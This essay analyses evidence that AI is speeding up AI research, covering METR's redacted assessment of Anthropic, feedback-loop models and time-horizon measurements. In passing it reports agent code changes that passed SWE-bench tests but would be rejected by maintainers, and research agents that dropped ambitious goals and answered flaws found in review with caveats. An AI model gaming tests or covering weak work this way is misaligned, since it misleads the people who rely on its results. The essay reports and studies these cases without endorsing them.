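Anthropic has also tested models' judgement, using 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent.

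Anthropic selected those moments because the researcher had chosen a poor next step. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. A model's overall win rate therefore depends on how often researchers choose poorly. If they chose poorly half the time and well the other half, Mythos Preview would win about 42 per cent of the time. At that rate, it could still be a useful adviser if researchers could recognise its better suggestions.

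### How much of the research AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes the scale, which Epoch AI developed and which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises.

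By August, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic based these figures on Slack messages and other internal records. It acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate its own work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

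The index measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster the work goes. If the 26 per cent had become instantaneous and nothing else had changed, research would be 1.35 times faster. The true figure could be higher, because AI also helps with most of the rest, or lower, because people still have to supervise. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time in August, and if they took on many extra tasks, the index would rise even if the original research went no faster.

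A fixed list of tasks would avoid part of this problem. Epoch AI has drawn up a first version that rates more than sixty AI research tasks from 0 to 5 for how much current AI automates them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes also tracking the share of a company's research spending that goes on capital. That share should rise if computers are replacing researchers.

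OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system could meet this definition and still save researchers little time if directing it and checking its results took almost as long as doing the work themselves.

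### A whole research project

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents ran a whole project on whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Results were scored on a scale where 0 per cent matched the weak supervisor's own performance and 100 per cent matched the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in a week. The agents, which proposed and tested their own ideas and shared their findings, reached 97 per cent.

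The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, about ten times what two people work in a week, so the experiment does not show that an agent gets more done in an hour than a person does. The agents were cheap, though, with computing costs of about $18,000, or a little over $22 an hour. People chose the problem and decided how to score it, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic deploys.

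The agents could also keep trying ideas until their score went up, but much research has no such score. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's judgement in choosing engineering and research goals still has large gaps.

Even when AI work can be scored automatically, a good score doesn't guarantee good work. In March 2026, METR reported on code changes that recent AI agents had written and that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. It found that the people who maintain the software would have rejected roughly half of these changes.

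### From one researcher to a whole laboratory

AI speeds up a laboratory as a whole less than it speeds up the researchers it helps most. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI makes 60 per cent of the work ten times faster. Those 60 hours shrink to 6 and the other 40 stay the same, so the project takes 46 hours, about 2.2 times faster than before. An engineer who does only the work that AI speeds up could truthfully report a tenfold gain. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would still take 40 hours, which is only 2.5 times faster.

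People can also mean different things by getting twice as much done. Kwa distinguishes serial uplift, which is like having every researcher work twice as fast, from parallel uplift, which is like having twice as many researchers. Parallel uplift helps a laboratory less because extra researchers interfere with each other's work.

To allow for the compute that research needs, Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of AI research is proportional to:

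(uplift of researchers)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

If compute stays the same, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times faster, and a laboratory needs an uplift of about 3.5 to double its research speed. Kwa thinks reaching 3.5 would basically require AI to automate more than 90 per cent of coding.

This could explain why Anthropic's official assessment was so much lower than its staff's. In April 2026, the company wrote that the acceleration with Mythos Preview was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress, and that most of it was in engineering rather than research judgement. By Greenblatt's formula, a true fourfold uplift would make research only 2.1 times faster. A twelvefold uplift would make it 3.9 times faster, about twice the acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic in October. Either the staff overestimated their gains or compute limits research more than the formula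 implies.

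## Has AI progress as a whole become faster?

Researchers could get several times more done with AI without making models improve any faster, if most of the extra work is unimportant or if improvements have become harder to find. Checking whether progress has sped up requires comparing how quickly models improve now with how quickly they improved before AI did much of the research. The most thorough attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, which covers a single company.

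### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

METR's assessment, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in his newsletter thezvi, lists what METR saw, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

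METR's main published measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in that year as in the two years before it.

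The estimate depends on how METR analyses the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, Anthropic would have needed about eleven months to do what used to take it a year, which is not a dramatic speedup.

Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Members of the METR team disagreed. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

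### What the index measures

METR's conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can check. METR is unsure how far the acceleration extends to other work, which includes much of what companies pay people to do. The index could also understate progress, because it has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Anthropic's models are also nearing full marks on more of the benchmarks, which leaves less room for scores to show further improvement.

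Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic problem. Nobody knows whether every point on an AI index represents the same amount of improvement, as every degree on a thermometer represents the same amount of warming. He argues that an index can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. If so, a steeper rise in the index doesn't by itself show that progress has become faster.

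This is a good reason not to take the 1.9 too literally, but it probably doesn't explain the whole effect. If the points at the top of the scale were easier to gain, every developer would seem to speed up as its models reached them. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4, so Anthropic's models seem to have sped up more than the field did.

METR offers two explanations for that gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later rise. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case Anthropic's scores may be the better guide to real progress.

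### What caused the acceleration

METR saw Anthropic's figures on training compute and is confident that faster compute growth did not cause the company's speedup. Compute may well have kept growing, but growth at the old rate can only explain progress at the old rate. If compute were the only driver of progress and had been tripling every year, it would have had to grow ninefold a year to double the pace, and METR would hardly have missed that in the company's figures.

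METR's finding weakens an explanation that outsiders favoured in the spring, that extra compute had caused the faster progress. On Anthropic's index, Claude Mythos Preview seemed to represent about six months of progress in two. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought the likeliest explanations were a fluke, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or an unusually large increase in compute. Mythos cost about five times as much as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times larger. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also suggested extra compute as a cause, and predicted that progress would slow again once compute returned to its trend. A large training run may still have helped Mythos, but METR's finding makes it an unlikely explanation for a whole year of faster progress.

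METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. So far, AI has mainly helped by assisting human researchers. As METR understands it, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

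METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration, and found no evidence that limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experimental compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This finding is relevant to the dispute over whether compute will run short, but METR is not confident in it, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Mowshowitz's summary that there are no clear bottlenecks is more definite than METR's conclusion.

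### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Readers can therefore examine the estimate of 1.9, but they cannot check why METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI or why it saw no major bottleneck. METR writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for people who saw it, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

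Several details affect how far readers can rely on METR's review. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, but it was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence.

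Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would help other companies go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

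### Anthropic's changing estimates

Anthropic's estimates rose during 2026. METR (2026) criticised the company's February risk report for overlooking the possibility of a substantial acceleration. In April, Anthropic said the effect of Mythos Preview was well short of a doubling. In its August risk report, it said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models.

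METR also read a private version of the August report, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

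METR therefore concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to an Associated Press story on KSL. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic also published estimates in its system cards, the documents that describe each new model's abilities and risks. It estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September, and about 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae, METR's estimate is higher than the Haiku 5.5 figure because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

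The August report compared Anthropic's research with what it would have been without AI, while METR's 1.9 is the ratio of the current pace of progress to the past pace, whatever caused the change. These comparisons can give different results. Suppose the old pace was 1, the new pace is 1.9, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9. Without AI, the pace today would be about 1.2. Progress would then be about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI, even though it is 1.9 times as fast as before.

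The difference matters because Anthropic has committed itself to a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than compute or other inputs. Just before METR published its assessment, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

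METR's published figures don't settle this, because the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides of two. METR also mentions reasons why Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a comparison with its fastest sustained rate would give a smaller number. Cotra is right that the second condition requires only a plausible cause, and METR's guess of 80 per cent seems enough to meet it.

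### Public measurements

The public record shows an acceleration that began earlier. Epoch AI fitted different curves to four measures of AI progress since 2023 and tested how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four, including the ECI and METR's time horizons, showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit was a separate, steeper line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Several other curves fitted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

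Since then, the best public score on the ECI has risen at a fairly steady rate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the increase after April 2024 at about 15 points a year, and Epoch's later data show about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. If the rate had doubled from 15 to 30 points a year in October 2025, the best model would have scored about 180 when Astra came out.

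Time horizons are less useful for deciding whether there was a second acceleration. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that they were growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, compared with about threefold before 2024. METR's own *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found a doubling every 89 days since 2024, or about 17-fold growth a year. Anthropic later gave a figure of one doubling every four months, or eightfold growth a year. These estimates all show faster growth than before 2024, but they differ too much to show whether the rate changed again in the past year.

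METR also considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its present set of tasks. In May, Todd used Anthropic's index to predict that Mythos Preview would have a time horizon of around 40 hours, but the longest task in the set was 30 hours. He expected a horizon of about six hours at 80 per cent reliability, which would also have been six months of progress in two months. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had been slightly above the trend at 50 per cent reliability and on or slightly below it at 80 per cent. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported from METR's own tests of public models that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also becoming harder to measure.

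Thomas Kwa, one of the main researchers behind the time-horizon results, warned in a note for METR (2026) that many readers think the results are more precise than they are. A 12-hour time horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for 12 hours. The model may finish much faster, or fail because real jobs are messier than tests.

*METR Time Horizons* expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027 for a reason unrelated to AI doing research. Developers had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning from a low base. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of their compute, it cannot grow faster than their total compute for long.

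Revenue is harder to manipulate than benchmarks, and its growth has been accelerating too. Todd found that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration is an effect of averaging. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate would have risen as Anthropic's share of the total grew, even if neither company had sped up.

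Todd also noticed that the price of renting chips, which had been falling by about 30 per cent a year, rose by 30 per cent in four months. He would expect this if better algorithms were making each chip more valuable, but a surge in demand for coding agents would have the same effect.

Counting discoveries avoids the problem of choosing a scale for capability. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used this approach in *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, a note for METR on public records from cyber security, mathematics and algorithms. Discoveries in cyber security and mathematics are evidence of what people can do with AI. Only discoveries in algorithms relate directly to the self-improvement loop, and companies keep many of their best algorithms secret.

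### How Anthropic could speed up while the public frontier did not

Unreleased models are one reason METR's assessment and the public ECI can both be right. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, according to The Indian Express. METR had their scores, but the public data did not include them. Mowshowitz thinks that the public models alone could support the view that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend, but that the internal models rule this out.

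A delay before release flattens the public trend only while the delay is getting longer. If a company always released its models four months after training them, the public would see the same acceleration four months late. But suppose the delay grows from four months to eight over the course of a year. The public then sees only eight months of the company's progress in those twelve months. If the company is moving at twice its old pace, those eight months equal 16 months of progress at the old pace, so the public sees a speed-up of 1.33 times instead of 2.

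Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the acceleration is visible only if one includes these internal models. The figures only partly support this. Adding the newest unreleased models raised the estimate for Anthropic from about 1.7 to 1.9, so most of the measured acceleration was there without them. Other differences must explain much of the gap between Anthropic's index and the public one.

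One difference is that the public frontier reflects only the best model from any company, so Anthropic could improve much faster without moving it if it started behind its rivals. Suppose Anthropic is 10 points behind a leader that gains 15 points a year, and Anthropic begins to gain 30 points a year. It would take eight months to catch up, and until then the industry's public record would show no change. After that, the frontier would rise faster unless Anthropic's growth had slowed.

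The two indexes may also use different tests. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while advanced mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's. He gave Anthropic's index more weight because coding agents matter more for a feedback loop. But different tests could not have explained why Mythos looked ahead of one trend and on the other in the spring, because both charts used Anthropic's scores for Mythos, as a reader pointed out under Todd's essay. Naam had converted those scores to Epoch AI's scale to compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google too. Mythos was ahead of Anthropic's earlier models but roughly where the industry's trend would have put the next leading model.

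That fits the lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers. The evidence for a faster pace is therefore much stronger for Anthropic than for the industry, and part of Anthropic's acceleration may have been catching up.

### One year at twice the pace

If the pace of AI progress doubled and stayed there, an index like the ECI would still rise in a straight line, only more steeply. Self-sustaining acceleration would require the pace to keep increasing, even when the number of people and the amount of compute stop growing. The table shows progress under four invented scenarios, measured in years at the old pace.

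| What happens to the pace | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| It doubles, then loses half of the remaining gain each year | 2 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| It doubles once and stays there | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| It doubles again every year | 2 | 6 | 14 | 30 |

The last three rows are identical after one year, and METR measured about one year of faster progress, so its data could fit a growth spurt, a permanent change or the beginning of an explosion.

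The speedup could be temporary in Jones's model, where improvements become harder to find. Suppose the return to research is 1, and that people and compute together triple research effort every year. Efficiency then also triples every year. If AI raises research effort to four times what it would otherwise be and the multiplier stays at four, efficiency grows faster at first. But the easier improvements run out sooner, and growth gradually returns to a tripling every year. To keep efficiency growing at double the original pace, or ninefold a year, research effort would also have to grow ninefold a year, so AI's multiplier would have to triple every year.

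Cotra uses similar reasoning to estimate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Total progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If each used to supply half and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
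2. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally and the Cobb–Douglas formula applies, the uplift in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times.
3. After months of faster progress, the remaining improvements are harder to find, so the uplift needed today is higher still. She suggests about ten times.

Cotra notes that this is close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff report, though METR considers those reports very weak evidence. Her third step offers another explanation for why such a large uplift would only double the pace. The staff may be right about how much more they get done, but each improvement may now take more work. But the estimate relies on the Cobb–Douglas assumption, and she calls it very uncertain.

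If METR's estimate is right and the doubled pace lasts, AI's help must have been growing quickly, which would be stronger evidence of feedback than a single jump in productivity. It would still not show that the feedback could sustain itself, because Anthropic's staff and compute have also been growing.

The factor itself may be rising, though the evidence is slight. METR thinks it may have given too little weight to evidence that some growth rates have recently increased again. Its estimate also rose from 1.7 to 1.9 when it added newer models, whereas models that followed the same faster trend should, on average, have left the estimate unchanged. But 1.7 is well within METR's confidence interval, so the difference could easily be chance. A second year of scores would be much more informative, particularly if Anthropic's compute and staff grew no faster than before.

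## Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Researchers don't have to wait for a second year of scores, because they can try to estimate the strength of the feedback loop directly. Cunningham and colleagues did this in September 2026 with the public data they could find. They rearranged the test for self-sustaining acceleration into a product of three numbers:

loop strength = return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of log efficiency

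Progress can keep accelerating on its own if the product is above 1. In a note for METR, two of the researchers call their estimates "very loose" and describe them as a first draft.

### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency had been tripling every year, according to Ho's 2024 estimate, and companies' staff and compute had been roughly tripling too.

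The researchers estimate that a model's ECI score rises by about 6.5 points each time algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.72), or 4.5 points for each doubling. Epoch AI's data shows this gain when training compute grows by the same factor, and the researchers assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency improves a model as much as doubling its training compute.

They had almost no evidence on how much research effort each ECI point adds, so they worked out how much it would have to add for the feedback to sustain itself. With a return of 1, a model that scores one point higher would have to raise a company's research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

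Cunningham and colleagues assessed progress so far by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Studies from early 2025 did not clearly show any uplift, while Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in spring 2026. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point (ln 4 / 16 = 0.087). Cunningham and colleagues stop there, since this is less than 15 per cent. Multiplying their three numbers gives a loop strength of 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56.

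At that strength, doubling efficiency adds 4.5 ECI points, and the better model raises research effort by about 48 per cent. But with a return of 1, the next doubling needs 100 per cent more effort to arrive as quickly as the last. The loop supplies about half of that increase, and the company has to supply the rest by hiring people and buying chips.

### A different estimate of algorithmic progress

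This result depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues also list Ho's 2026 estimate, in which efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, but they don't use it in their formula. If they did, and research inputs still tripled every year, the return to research would be the 2.1 calculated earlier. That would raise the loop strength from well below the threshold to 1.2, which is above it.

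The 1.2 is probably too high, because it combines a recent estimate of progress with an older estimate of inputs. Cunningham and colleagues justify their tripling of inputs partly by noting that their efficiency figure also dates from 2024. AI companies have since started running many AI agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Any help from these agents also counts as research effort. If staff and compute tripled research effort over a year and AI's help doubled it again, effort grew sixfold.

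The table shows the loop strength for different rates of progress, keeping the other two numbers as they were.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Loop strength if effort triples each year | Loop strength if effort grows sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| 3-fold | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| 3.5-fold | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| 10-fold | 1.18 | 0.72 |

Even with tenfold progress, the loop strength drops below 1 once effort grows by more than about 3.7-fold a year. Some critics of METR's assessment of Anthropic think that research inputs have grown very fast. *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, mentions the objection that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up, but compute for experiments and for running AI agents is also a research input.

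The 6.5 could also be wrong, because it assumes that better algorithms are as good as more compute at every scale, and Gundlach's experiments suggest they are not. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only until they outrun the available training compute. Beyond that point, further efficiency gains don't increase capability, so the loop strength is zero no matter how useful AI is to researchers.

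### Why Naam finds a much weaker loop

Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. A loop strength of 0.56 would only have to be 1.8 times stronger. Naam's chart of the loop is based on Cunningham and colleagues' model, so the difference probably comes from his inputs.

If the loop has to become 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, its strength is now 0.1 to 0.2. Assuming the return to research is still 1 and the ECI response is still 6.5, each ECI point adds only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. Over 16 points, the uplift would be 1.3 to 1.6 instead of 4.

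Two corrections reduce the fourfold uplift substantially. First, Cunningham and colleagues themselves think the figure is very likely an overestimate, and the technical workers METR surveyed put the gain in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times. Second, AI doesn't multiply experimental compute. Greenblatt's formula allows for this by giving researchers a weight of 0.55.

| Uplift of researchers over 16 ECI points | Weight of researchers in research effort | Loop strength | How many times stronger it would have to be |
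|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 6.5 |
| 1.4 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 13 |

With both corrections, a twofold uplift falls inside Naam's range. The original calculation also mixes evidence from two different models, because Anthropic's staff were describing their work with Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

Cunningham and colleagues offer a second way to estimate what each ECI point adds, without surveys. Older research on the trade-off between better models and more computation implies that an extra ECI point is worth about as much as running 16 to 35 per cent more copies of the same model. The effect on total research effort depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI. If that share were a tenth, the loop strength would be between 0.1 and 0.2, the same range as Naam's. The tenth is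 only an example, since AI companies don't publish the share, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low.

By this method, the loop gets stronger as companies spend more of their budgets on running AI systems that do research, even if the models become no more useful. At the optimistic end, the loop strength would reach 1 when running AI took about half of all research spending, while at the pessimistic end it would fall just short of 1 even if running AI took all of it. The 100-fold rise at OpenAI means AI's share of research compute was below 1 per cent at the start of 2026, so the increase has had little time to affect an average that begins in early 2025.

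In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also argues that benchmarks exaggerate how useful AI is in real research. He draws on data about how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could do inside OpenAI at 80 per cent reliability grew much more slowly than AI 2027, a well-known forecast of explosive progress, had implied. It also grew more slowly than METR's time horizons would suggest if extended using the ECI. This supports a low value for each ECI point, though progress can fall well short of AI 2027 and still be fast. Naam says that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

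I think his range better describes the period since early 2025 as a whole, mainly because the fourfold uplift is so doubtful.

 It says less about how strong the loop is now.

### Is the loop getting stronger?

An average doesn't show changes along the way. Cunningham and colleagues think AI's usefulness to researchers rises faster as models improve, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, when models could not do any part of a researcher's job.

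The uplift that Anthropic's staff report tripled from 4 in March 2026 to about 12 in October. With a return of 1, that is enough to reach the threshold if the tripling came from a model improvement of about 7 ECI points or less. The best public score has been rising by about 15 points a year, or about 9 in seven months, which would make the loop strength 0.8. If Anthropic's own models improved twice as fast, the tripling took about 18 points and the loop strength was only 0.4. The staff's estimates are too unreliable to show that the loop has crossed the threshold, but the calculation does show that faster progress is not by itself evidence of a stronger loop, because the uplift has to grow faster too.

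### Losses and delays between generations

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes the same distinction between fast progress and self-amplifying progress. His test resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is the average number of people each patient infects:

R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that remains once the next model is in use, and σ is how much harder the same gain makes further progress. (This σ is not the elasticity of substitution.) Small gains grow from one generation to the next if R is above 1 and fade if R is below 1.

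An AI system's idea for a better model may fail its tests, or wait weeks for a reviewer or for chips. If a is 0.3, σ is 0.2 and half of the benefit of such ideas reaches the next model, R is 0.75. If better testing raises that share to 80 per cent, R rises to 1.2 with no change in the current model. People can remain part of this process if they evaluate and use AI's work efficiently. Even a fully automated process can waste most of what it produces.

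Adding people or compute speeds up progress in Burtsev's basic model without changing R. The time between generations also limits how quickly gains can amplify. If R is 1.2 and each generation takes six months, a small extra gain grows by at most a fifth per generation and needs almost two years to double. A company could therefore cross the threshold long before anyone could see it in benchmark scores. Burtsev concludes that researchers need to measure the feedback and the growing difficulty over several generations, and that the slope of a benchmark chart can't answer the question.

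Amplification can also end as capability approaches the limit of the present research approach. In Burtsev's reference case, current capability is 0, the limit is 1, and σ equals 2 / (1 − capability). σ therefore rises from 2 to 4 halfway to the limit and to 10 at four-fifths of the way. A loop that began with R at 1.5 and a constant benefit from AI would fall below the threshold a third of the way to the limit. Burtsev chose these values for illustration, and a scientific breakthrough could move the limit.

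Companies also learn from each other, so a group of them can be above the threshold even if no single company is. Suppose two similar companies each have an R of 0.6, and each company's gains also raise the other's research productivity enough to add 0.5. The combined value is then 1.1. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate may already include some of this effect, because its figure for algorithmic progress comes from the whole field.

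### How fast and how far an acceleration would run

Tom Davidson of Forethought, who studied the speed and size of a software explosion with Thomas Houlden in 2025, has suggested that AI capabilities could increase a thousandfold in a single year. He thinks that perhaps only a few dozen people are behind the biggest advances today, and that a company could replace them with thousands or millions of automated researchers. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports his estimate along with a more cautious one from interviews with AI researchers, in which progress speeds up by a factor of 2 to 20.

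If the thousandfold leap refers to algorithmic efficiency, it equals a little over six years of progress at a rate of tripling every year. By Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, it would add about 45 points to the ECI, or about three years of progress at the recent public rate.

The leap could come from research speeding up sharply when AI takes it over, from a feedback loop that makes each doubling faster than the last, or from both. The table uses Jones's equation with β set to 1 and people and compute held fixed. It shows how long a thousandfold gain would take if efficiency starts out tripling every year, and if automation first makes progress ten times faster.

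| Loop strength | With no initial jump | With a tenfold initial jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 36 years | 3.6 years |
| 1 | 6.3 years | 7.6 months |
| 1.2 | 3.7 years | 4.4 months |

Crossing the threshold does not by itself produce a thousandfold gain in a year, and a weak loop can produce a lot of progress before it slows down. With an initial tenfold jump and a loop strength of 0.56, efficiency would rise 32-fold in less than eight months. For governments trying to prepare, the size of that jump could matter as much as whether the loop sustains itself.

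### Could AI research go the way of mathematics?

Dwarkesh Patel expects such a jump because AI has improved very quickly in fields where it can check its answers. He thinks AI research is surprisingly similar to the kind of mathematics AI is good at, because both reward persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields.

Patel then estimates what would happen once AI matched the best human researchers. AI already works about ten times as fast as a human, and it can work all 168 hours of the week, while a person works about 40. Each automated researcher would therefore do 42 times as much as a person, which he rounds up to 50. He also expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times more practice environments than exist today, which would further improve the next models.

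If uplift rose from 4 to 50 over the next 16 ECI points, it would grow by about 16 per cent per point, just enough to cross Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. But compute would still limit research. A fiftyfold uplift with the same chips would make research only about 8.6 times faster, by Greenblatt's formula.

Patel's comparison works best for the parts of AI research where results can be tested quickly, such as making a training program run faster. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a trial on research that has no quick test. A team led from Princeton asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers for their research questions, then gave these to AI agents with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The researchers reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both.

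The agents suggested some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them on the basis of poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and left more than half of their budget for AI models unspent. When their own reviews found problems, they mostly added caveats. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers, who knew that AI had written them, may have preferred their own approach. Still, the agents failed in judgement and persistence, and Patel's argument relies on persistence.

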